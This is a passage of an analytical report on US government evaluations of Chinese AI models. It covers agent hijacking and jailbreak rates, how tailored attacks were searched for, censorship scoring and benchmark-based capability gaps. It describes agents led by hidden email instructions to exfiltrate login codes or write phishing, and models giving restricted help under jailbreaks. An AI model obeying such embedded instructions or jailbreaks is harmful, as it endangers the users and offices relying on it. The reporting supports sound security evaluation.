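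A buyer can learn little about risk from a ratio alone. A twelvefold difference could mean 6 percent against 0.5 percent, which a careful office might tolerate, or 96 percent against 8 percent. Some of the underlying rates appear in two news reports, Ticong's (2025) *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The table lists these rates alongside NIST's own jailbreak figures.

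| What happened in the test | DeepSeek | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tried to send out two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |
| Agent produced phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) | Daily Security Review |
| Model answered overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | NIST |
| Model gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses under public jailbreaks | 95–100% | 5–12% | Ticong |

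The jailbreak figures of 94 and 8 percent also differ by a factor of about 12, but they come from a separate test. Ticong's range for DeepSeek starts slightly above NIST's 94 percent, so the two presumably cover different models or sets of requests.

NIST's press release doesn't give the number of scenarios or a margin of error, and CAISI called the results preliminary, according to MeriTalk. But chance cannot explain the 86-point gap in the jailbreak results. Even if CAISI had used only 50 requests, the standard error on each figure would have been 3 or 4 percentage points.

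Repeated attempts can also raise an attacker's chance of success well above the measured hijacking rates. By the formula above, an attack that works 4 percent of the time could have up to a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries. One that works 37 percent of the time could be almost certain to succeed in the same number of tries. These are upper limits, because in practice some attacks keep failing. The American models in this test were much harder to hijack, but an office should not treat their 4 percent rate as safe, because a patient attacker could still have got through.

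The weak point in the figure of 12 is the comparison group. CAISI used "frontier" to mean GPT-5 and Opus 4, which are both closed, and left out gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the evaluation. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, CAISI's full report, describes gpt-oss as matching or exceeding the robustness of every DeepSeek model against hijacking, so it may have only tied with at least one of them. An office that switched from R1-0528 to gpt-oss could not count on a twelvefold improvement, or perhaps on much improvement at all.

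The jailbreak result was different. DeepSeek's models helped with most of the malicious requests, which covered harmful biology, hacking and other cybercrime. According to the full report, gpt-oss and the closed American models did not. Since gpt-oss is also open-weight, publishing the weights did not by itself make a model vulnerable to a common jailbreak.

### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

Ten months later CAISI tested a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, that did much better. For the hijacking tests, CAISI used its private benchmark HijackEval, in which an agent works with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It collected 31 hijacking attacks from public sources and combined four attacker tasks with three places to hide the attack (an email, a calendar event and a document). For each model and each combination, CAISI found the strongest attack on one set of scenarios and then measured it on another.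 This lets the attacker choose an effective attack without letting a lucky result on one scenario decide the score.

None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. This is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the true hijacking rate is zero. A model that is never hijacked in 100 independent scenarios could still have a true rate of about 3 percent.

CAISI then tried attacks tailored to each model, using an automated system that proposes an attack, tests it and searches for a stronger one. CAISI recorded how the best attack so far improved during the search. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This test used only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, so it is weaker evidence for a ranking than the test with public attacks. CAISI accordingly called GLM-5.2 only "probably more robust" than other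 open-weight models.

The other open-weight models in these tests were DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, both Chinese. CAISI's separate evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May covered only capabilities, not hijacking or jailbreaks, so the GLM-5.2 assessment filled part of that gap. The American models in the security tests, three versions of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were all closed. The comparison included no successor to gpt-oss.

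GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the public jailbreaks did little to change that and often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits for known software flaws, without an openly malicious purpose, even though each task could run to 300 messages. Its refusals seem to depend more on malicious wording than on how dangerous the work is. Any developer would find it hard to decide which exploit requests a model should refuse, since people who defend software also build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is.

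GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, both with and without a jailbreak. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models did. The American models had a clear advantage on this test, but its set-up also favored them more than that of any other test.

CAISI changed the benchmark between 2025 and 2026, so the two sets of scores do not form a trend. But the GLM-5.2 results show that at least one Chinese open-weight model can resist every public hijacking attack in CAISI's collection and most openly malicious requests about hacking, so the weaknesses found in the first evaluation are not common to all such models.

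### Bare weights against finished products

In 2026, CAISI ran the Chinese models as bare weights but tested the American models through cloud services, with the same system-level safeguards that the public gets, including any filters the developer had set up for particular subjects. Both setups match how people use the models, since a person who pays for Opus 4.8 cannot turn off Anthropic's filters.

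The comparison is less useful for judging which model was trained better. Some of the American lead on biology may come from filters that detect dangerous questions and block answers the model would have given. Filters probably matter less for hijacking. An email with instructions to forward a file doesn't mention viruses or malware, so a filter for dangerous subjects is unlikely to block it.

CAISI could have measured how much protection came from the models' training and how much from the filters. For its capability tests, it ran versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. It could have run the safeguard tests on those same versions. Instead, the assessment reports the American models' capabilities without filters and their safety with filters. Each choice makes sense for its own test, but the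 public cannot get a version of Opus 4.8 that has both the unfiltered capabilities and the filtered safety. A reader who looks only at the charts will therefore get a somewhat flattering picture of the American products.

The 2025 set-up was probably similar. Ticong wrote that CAISI assessed models on "locally run weights rather than vendor APIs". That can be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but CAISI almost certainly reached the three closed models through a hosted service. NIST did not state in its press release which filters were running, so readers can't tell from it how much they helped. The cleanest comparison in the evaluation is between DeepSeek and gpt-oss, because anyone can run both from downloaded weights.

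But missing filters cannot explain all of DeepSeek's poor results. *Security Stress Test*, a study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the research group FAR.AI, tested the model through DeepSeek's own API, where the company can run any filters it likes. It tried three kinds of attack that need little expertise, including a public jailbreak, and got past the safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of cases in every subject area. The jailbroken model remained nearly as capable as before in biology, chemistry and coding. By a customer's standards, this is a serious failure of the service DeepSeek provides.

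CAISI's tests are most useful to buyers whose planned setup resembles the one tested. A department that wants an agent to read its email, and is choosing between a subscription to a closed American model and a self-hosted copy of DeepSeek V4 without added safeguards, should take the hijacking results seriously, and they favor the American model. The results are less informative for a department that would add its own filters to GLM-5.2, because CAISI did not test that setup.

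The risks that matter to a buyer also depend on who might attack. Hijacking matters to any office whose agent reads text from strangers and can send messages or run programs. Jailbreaks matter more to a company that offers a chatbot to the public, because some users will try to misuse it. In an office where ten trusted employees use a model to summarize planning documents, whether it will answer questions about malware is a minor concern.

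American models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. Attack success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones as well, but seldom the other way around. An attacker who hijacks a well-defended model can therefore try the same method on offices that use a weaker one.

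### Open weights, safety training or nationality

Chinese models might have done worse in CAISI's tests for at least three reasons: they are Chinese, their weights are open and run without filters, or their developers have spent less on safety training. CAISI's 2025 evaluation does little to separate these causes because it included three Chinese open-weight models, one American open-weight model, three American closed models and no Chinese closed models.

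Hartford called the jailbreak gap "a resource issue", writing that DeepSeek spent less money on safety training. He also called the larger gpt-oss model "hilariously easy to jailbreak", which appears to contradict CAISI. Both may be right, because CAISI tested gpt-oss against well-known jailbreaks, and Hartford, who makes uncensored models for a living, has other methods.

OpenAI had at least treated the refusals as part of the release, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes safety as "foundational" to its approach to open models. But Cisco, the network equipment company, later tested both gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard, a variant OpenAI intended for filtering other models' inputs and outputs. Cisco concluded that none of the versions gave adequate protection alone, especially when an attacker could work toward a forbidden answer over several messages. In single-message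 tests, a model's size seemed to matter more than the extra safeguard training.

One American open-weight model cannot represent all of them, and outside researchers have tested others. In early 2025, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automatic jailbreaking program with 50 harmful prompts on a set of models that included Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, another American open-weight model. DeepSeek R1 was the only model that failed on all 50, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's o1-preview, a closed model, failed on 26 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Headlines focused on R1's 100 percent failure rate, but a single refusal would have lowered it to 98 percent.

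In a July 2026 test, the cloud company Ubicloud compared Claude Opus 4.8 with the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Ubicloud added no filters or instructions of its own, except where a benchmark required them. Opus 4.8 did better than all three, including the American model, which is what one would expect if the closed model's training or filters made the difference. Ubicloud reached DeepSeek and Kimi through their makers' APIs and Nemotron through an American host, so unseen filters may have affected the scores. Ubicloud also sells cloud services, which gives it a commercial interest in how customers run models.

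Closed American models can be easier to hijack than Chinese ones. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) studied "resource hijacking", an attack that works through the resources an agent uses for its task. It tested four models in the same agent program, OpenClaw, with the same tools and settings. The attacks succeeded 89.6 percent of the time against GPT-5.5, 84.1 percent against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 82.8 percent against Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The fourth model, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, also resisted the attacks better than GPT-5.5. In CAISI's tailored hijacking test a month earlier, GPT-5.5 had been among the closed models that held out longer than any open-weight one. A model that resists instructions hidden in an email can still be vulnerable to other hijacking methods, so a ranking from one kind of attack is a poor guide to another.

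Some results on refusals also favor Chinese models. *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) reported on a red-team analysis of leading Chinese open models, one of which matched or beat Claude and GPT in safety tests. Some methods also defeat the safety training of both Chinese and American models. *Illusory Safety* (2025), also from FAR.AI, found that a small amount of further training removed the refusals from DeepSeek R1 without reducing the quality of its answers. The same was true of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, closed American models that their makers let customers train further.

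Models from the same Chinese company, subject to the same laws, can differ widely in how easily they are jailbroken, which suggests that nationality does not explain the weakness. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested two DeepSeek models of the same generation, V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale. With no attack, V3.2 gave a harmful answer 0.33 percent of the time and Speciale 11.67 percent. Under jailbreaks, V3.2's rate rose to 9.6 percent and Speciale's to 45.33 percent, nearly five times as high.

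A developer's nationality could still be a useful clue for a buyer who knows nothing else about a model. The Chinese models that CAISI has tested have mostly done worse than the American ones, and if Chinese developers tend to spend less on safety training, an untested Chinese model will probably be weak too. Once a model has been tested, though, the results are much better evidence than nationality of how easily it can be hijacked or jailbroken, unless it has hidden triggers that the test missed.

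Another developer can also repair weak refusals, at least in part. Soon after CAISI published its first evaluation, Ticong reported that two Chinese institutions, Huawei and Zhejiang University, had retrained R1 to make a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Huawei says it blocks nearly all common threats.

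## Tests for political censorship, and why they stopped appearing

Chinese law regulates what a chatbot may tell the public, so a developer's nationality explains more about a model's political answers than about its resistance to hijacking. CAISI published measurements of those answers in September and December 2025, but its three evaluations of Chinese models between May and July 2026 contain none.

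### How the score works

For its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. CAISI then checked the answers for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives. It defines the resulting CCP alignment score as the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with when answering a question.

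The German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek in Chinese whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, and the model answered that Taiwan had always been an inseparable part of China. If CAISI's list had four talking points for that question and the answer agreed with only that one, the answer would score 25 percent. The model's overall score would be the average across all questions.

A model can score low by refusing to answer, even though CAISI presents the score as a measure of censorship. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 agrees with no talking point, so by CAISI's definition it should score zero on that question. Refusals were common in early tests of DeepSeek. The Washington Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek refused to answer most of the 1,156 sensitive questions that Promptfoo, an AI security firm, asked it in January 2025.

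NIST's press release doesn't say who wrote the questions, although it mentions that CAISI built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies. It also doesn't explain how CAISI decided that a narrative was "inaccurate and misleading". That decision matters because not all party talking points are false. The claim that there is no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs is false, but Taiwan's status is a political dispute. The party's boast that China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty is broadly true, so a model that agreed with it would not be misleading anyone.

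Grading is another weak point in tests of this kind. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) used a single AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score 720 answers from nine models on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda that denies established facts), with a separate mark for refusals. Humans and the AI agreed only 54 to 57 percent of the time on a related task, sorting answers into eight types. The paper therefore treats its scores as rough rankings.

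### The results by language

According to NIST, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models did. Ticong gave rates for one of the three DeepSeek models, V3.1, which agreed with misleading talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones. The rate for the American models was 2 to 3 percent, so V3.1's rate in English was only about twice theirs.

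If CAISI asked all 190 questions in each language, the standard error on V3.1's English score is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points in English could be partly chance. The gap of 9 or 10 points in Chinese is too large to be explained by chance alone.

The American models did not score zero either. One likely reason is that their training data also includes Chinese state media. Fortune (2026) reported on a *Nature* study of China's media that identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public dataset for training language models. Fortune added that the evidence did not show Beijing deliberately manipulating OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

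In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI called it "highly censored" in Chinese, at about the same level as DeepSeek's R1-0528, and "relatively uncensored" in the other three languages. CAISI had added questions and narratives since September, so the two sets of scores are not comparable, and Kimi's 7 percent in English does not show that it is more slanted than V3.1, which scored 5 percent.

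Other researchers have found a similar difference between languages. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high by asking both models the same questions in Simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China), Traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong) and English. R1 showed the most bias in Simplified Chinese and almost none in English. A study described by CEPA, a Washington think tank, also concluded that the risk depends partly on "which language you ask in".

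By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that three Chinese chatbots answered more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics almost the same way in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The study counted refusals as censorship, whereas CAISI's score probably misses them. It also tested chatbots, whose developers can add filters that work in any language, while CAISI ran downloaded weights. An English-speaking office may therefore see more censorship in DeepSeek's app than in a copy of the model it hosts itself.

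Censorship may also have increased over time. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) cited research by Alex Colville of the China Media Project that seemed to show this. CAISI's results are consistent with it, since the most censored Chinese model it had tested by December was R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1.

### Chinese content rules and the weights

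In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures requiring generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" (quoted in Lawfare) and forbidding content that incites subversion of the state or undermines national unity. A 2024 technical standard sets out how developers should test their models. They need at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. They need another 500 that it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of those, so a model that avoided politics altogether would fail.

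These rules therefore favor models that can give an acceptable account of Chinese history as well as models that refuse certain questions. The party has long called this "guiding public opinion". China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) dates the term to the aftermath of the Tiananmen massacre and describes guidance as a broader form of control than removing unwanted information.

The measures cover services offered to the public in China. They do not clearly require a developer to censor weights it publishes for users abroad. But a company that wants to sell in China needs a compliant model, and training a second one for foreign users would cost more.

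There is good evidence that the restrictions are in the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) found that R1 stays censored when users run it outside DeepSeek's servers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which it calls a "Chinese government alignment feature". The researchers turned it up and down while the models answered 30 neutrally worded questions, to test how much it controlled the answers.

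*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far a model's answers departed from those of other models, rather than checking them against a list of false narratives. On 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, R1 stood out in all ten categories, but a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. A host's instructions or settings might explain the difference. On 100 sensitive questions about American politics, neither copy stood out, but most of the comparison models were Western, so this method could not detect a slant that Western models share.

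### Is censorship a security matter?

The House select committee made the charge in its strongest form. Its report, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked*, describes a model that "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". To get from there to a threat to national security takes several steps:

- Chinese developers train their models to follow the party line, because the law at home requires it.
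- This training stays in the weights when someone downloads them.
- People who use the model, or a product built on it, do not know that it slants some answers.
- If enough people rely on such answers, Beijing gains influence over what Americans believe or decide.

The tests support the claims about training and weights fairly well, at least in Chinese. It is also plausible that users are unaware of the censorship. Anyone who asks DeepSeek about Tiananmen Square will notice a refusal, but an omission in a fluent answer is harder to spot. CEPA reported that researchers who got Qwen to reveal its reasoning found instructions to keep answers about China "positive and constructive" and emphasize achievements, but to remain "neutral and objective" about the United States. Customers of a company that has renamed a Chinese model have even less reason to be suspicious.

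The claim about influence has the least evidence. CAISI's two evaluations measured what models write, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The questions were all about China, which seldom comes up when people program with Cursor or ask Airbnb for a refund. Supporters of the argument can point to reach and intent. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Chinese developers have built competitive models despite the censorship. In his August 2026 letter, Khanna cited Qu Yingpu, the editor of the party's main journal, who had written that AI was becoming an "action tool" that would help the party reach audiences abroad. That ambition is a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that the party has succeeded.

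Chinese models can also have worrying political tendencies that don't come from the Chinese government. *Hawkish AI?*, by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, tested DeepSeek on more than 400 hypothetical international crises. Its responses resembled those of other models prone to escalation, some of them American.

The argument is stronger where slanted information enters a practical decision. Cyril Gorlla, head of the San Francisco AI company CTGT, said that financial firms worry about how a model based on Chinese weights would describe the risks in China's property sector. Lawfare discussed a more direct link to computer security: the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek wrote worse code when its instructions contained terms such as "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs", even when they were irrelevant to the coding task. Such a flaw could harm programmers with no interest in Chinese politics.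 CrowdStrike suspected an accidental side effect of political training, and warned that other companies' models may have their own trigger words.

### Can developers train the censorship out?

Critics of the security argument reply that anyone with the weights can change them. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released R1 1776, a version of R1 further trained to answer questions about some 300 topics censored in China. Programmers have posted other "uncensored" copies on Hugging Face.

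*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a newer case, in which CTGT trained a smaller model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. Each pair contained a question about China and a similar question about something else. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

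CTGT tested only one pair of models, and the study does not establish why the censorship did not carry over. The company had designed the new model for financial reasoning, so its training data may have contained few political answers to copy. CTGT also sells distilled models, although it says they do not use Chinese models.

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its tests, developers who built on Chinese models "struggled to remove embedded information guidance". The two findings may be compatible, because a developer can easily check whether a model still refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square but would need to know a lot about China to notice which facts it plays down. CTGT's result also concerns a new model trained on DeepSeek's answers, while the Swedish report covers products built on the Chinese models themselves.

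Retraining is therefore a reasonable remedy for a company that knows it has a problem and can test the result, but it doesn't help a customer who doesn't know which model the product uses.

### The American order on "woke AI"

On the day it published the AI Action Plan in July 2025, the White House issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Neutrality means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. If a supplier breaks these terms and the agency ends the contract, the supplier may have to pay to remove the model.

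This makes American complaints about political conditions on AI somewhat awkward. The US and Chinese governments both want models to tell the truth, and both have named ideas they consider distortions of it. The Action Plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk, while asking CAISI to look for Chinese Communist Party talking points.

But setting terms as a customer is very different from censorship. An American developer that dislikes the order can give up federal contracts and sell the same model to everyone else, while a Chinese developer that rejects the 2023 measures cannot legally offer its chatbot to the Chinese public. The American terms are also public, and suppliers can meet them partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models. Chinese users can read the general rules, but they cannot see which questions a developer has trained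 its model to refuse.

The difference is smaller if suppliers keep only one version of each model. A company that adjusts its model to please federal buyers may sell that version to the public as well, just as a Chinese developer releases abroad the weights it trained for its home market. CAISI asked the American models only about China. A test of political slant that treated all developers alike would also check American models for deference to Washington.

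### The results stop

| Model | Published | What CAISI reported | Political results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, adoption | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capability, adoption | Yes, in four languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability, cost | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, cyber skill, hijacking, safeguards | None |
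| Kimi K3 (with the British institute) | July 2026 | Cyber skill | None |

The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 partly explains why no censorship test appeared for it. The model's weights were not yet public, and UK AISI and CAISI wrote that they had run only a selection of cyber tests because of the hosting. This explanation does not apply to GLM-5.2, which CAISI ran on its own servers. CAISI already had a set of questions in four languages, and asking them would have taken little effort compared with hacking tasks of up to 300 messages each. CAISI may have run the test without publishing the results, as the Action Plan allows.

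Khanna asked about this in his letter to Lutnick of August 13, 2026, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published. He objected to the "recent cessation of publishing information on PRC AI models' propaganda and censorship". He also complained about CAISI's leadership changes and reports that officials had blocked some of its assessments. He based the claim that publication had stopped on press reports, including Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. CAISI's own publications support the claim.

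Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for disinformation, propaganda and agreement with party talking points, and requested a reply by September 1. Lutnick does not appear to have answered publicly.

Several explanations are possible, but no published evidence favors any of them. CAISI may have prioritized cyber attacks as the models became better at them. The administration may have become uneasy about a federal office ruling on which political statements are misleading, or may have wanted to avoid irritating Beijing before Trump met Xi in September. Low censorship scores in English would also have made a weak case for restrictions. The gap is awkward for officials who call censorship a security risk, because buyers have no CAISI censorship score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. The most recent model with such a score is Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released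 in November 2025 and has since replaced.

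## Capability, price and cyber skill: measuring a rival or measuring a danger?

CAISI stopped publishing political scores, but all its published evaluations of Chinese models include some measure of capability. Lutnick took DeepSeek's low scores on these measures as proof that America dominates, while the House committees took the hacking skill of a newer Chinese model as a warning. A hospital may learn nothing about its own safety from a figure that matters a great deal to an American company selling a competing model, so it helps to know how CAISI arrives at each figure.

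### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. CAISI ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, from school mathematics contests to hacking puzzles. The raw percentages are hard to combine. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one mathematics benchmark and 44 percent on a programming one, and an average of the two would depend mostly on how hard the tasks were.

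CAISI therefore borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed to work out from exam results both how able the students are and how hard the questions are. The AI models take the place of the students and the benchmark tasks the place of the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability *p* that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference between them:

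*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. As its ability rises above that, its chance of success, *p*, climbs toward 1. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of which models solved which tasks. The method can also estimate missing results. V4 Pro's score of 32 percent on the hacking benchmark, for example, is an estimate from the part that CAISI used.

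CAISI scales the scores in its charts so that a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50 percent chance gives odds of 1 and a 90 percent chance gives odds of 9. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

On this scale OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. With a 460-point gap, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61 percent of the time.

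CAISI gives each of the two scores a 95 percent margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true gap is probably between 420 and 500 points, which means odds 11 to 18 times as high. The margin covers only statistical error, and a different choice of benchmarks could move the scores by more.

A single score also doesn't show which fields a model is good at. CAISI weighted five fields equally (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so if a model improved only at hacking, its overall score would rise much less than its danger might warrant. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking.

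### Why DeepSeek's figures imply two months and CAISI's eight

CAISI measures a capability lag by finding the American model with about the same ability and counting the months between the two releases. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

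The benchmark scores in CAISI's evaluation show where the disagreement comes from.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
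| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve contest mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Solve contest mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the last six benchmarks and came close on the other two. On the first three, none of which DeepSeek had included in its own report, it trailed by 14 to 17 points. (GPT-5.5's lead looks smaller here than a factor of 14 would suggest, because each benchmark mixes easy tasks that both models solve with hard ones that neither can, and this pulls the percentages together.)

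A developer writes its release report after seeing the scores, so it can lead with the tests that went well. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. It also included two benchmarks whose tasks are not public. CAISI wrote PortBench and has kept it private, and the ARC Prize Foundation lets only a few outside parties see the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. Public questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can train its model on similar ones.

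Practice of this sort may have played a part, since V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public programming benchmark and 16 points behind on the private one, PortBench. But PortBench may also separate the models better because it is harder. Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also fell 14 points behind on the hacking puzzles, which are public. V4 Pro may be weaker at long tasks that require an agent to plan and use tools.

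Others have suspected Chinese developers of training models to score well on benchmarks. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, thought in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot might have tuned Kimi K3 to the benchmarks in a way that somewhat reduced its wider ability. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 said that models trained by unauthorized distillation may appear to match the originals on some benchmarks but do not match their full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months before but was no longer always true, citing the hacking skill of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

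### Do the settings hold open-weight models back?

A model's results also depend on how the tester runs it. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking skill between open-weight and closed models. AISI acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because it did not look for the instructions and settings that suit each one.

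CAISI's setup raises the same question. It gave every model the same simple agent program and the same token allowance. For PortBench and the hacking puzzles, the allowance was one million "weighted" tokens per task, with each token the model writes counted in full and each token it reads counted as much less. This is fair in one sense, but a model trained to work with different agent software may score lower, and the same number of tokens costs more on some models than on others. A user of a cheap model can afford to let it work longer or try again.

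Small changes in how a model is tested can affect its scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without the standard prompt wording that Z.ai recommends for such questions, so it used that wording for the published scores. It also ran both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro at their developers' recommended settings, with reasoning set to maximum.

Some later evidence suggests that the agent software affects scores. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was run inside Anthropic's agent program Claude Code for FrontierSWE, an independent benchmark of difficult programming projects. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. In CAISI's own agent program, GLM-5.2 had scored 42 percent on PortBench, against 61 percent for Opus 4.8 and 78 percent for GPT-5.5. The benchmarks are different, so these results do not show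 that CAISI's setup was at fault, but they are a reason to treat the eight-month estimate as somewhat uncertain and perhaps a little too long. Settings that "slightly" lower a score are unlikely to account for the whole six-month gap between CAISI's estimate and DeepSeek's.

### The gap before and after V4 Pro

In late 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model up to then, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The detailed scores are more mixed. Kimi scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on one hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench, but no higher on another, Cybench. It beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on seven of eight benchmarks and narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest. It trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 on agentic hacking and programming.

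GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had rated its model higher in coding, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but on PortBench it scored well below Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai had named.

Some of the two months that Chinese developers appeared to gain between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 may come from a change in CAISI's benchmarks. The list for GLM-5.2 left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had one of its worst results, and added a second hacking benchmark, ExploitBench. On seven of the eight benchmarks for which CAISI gives scores for both models, the two were within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on the hacking puzzles, by 39 percent to 32. Fixing the list in advance protects an evaluation from selective reporting, but it does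 not make the results comparable with those of an evaluation that used a different list.

### Price

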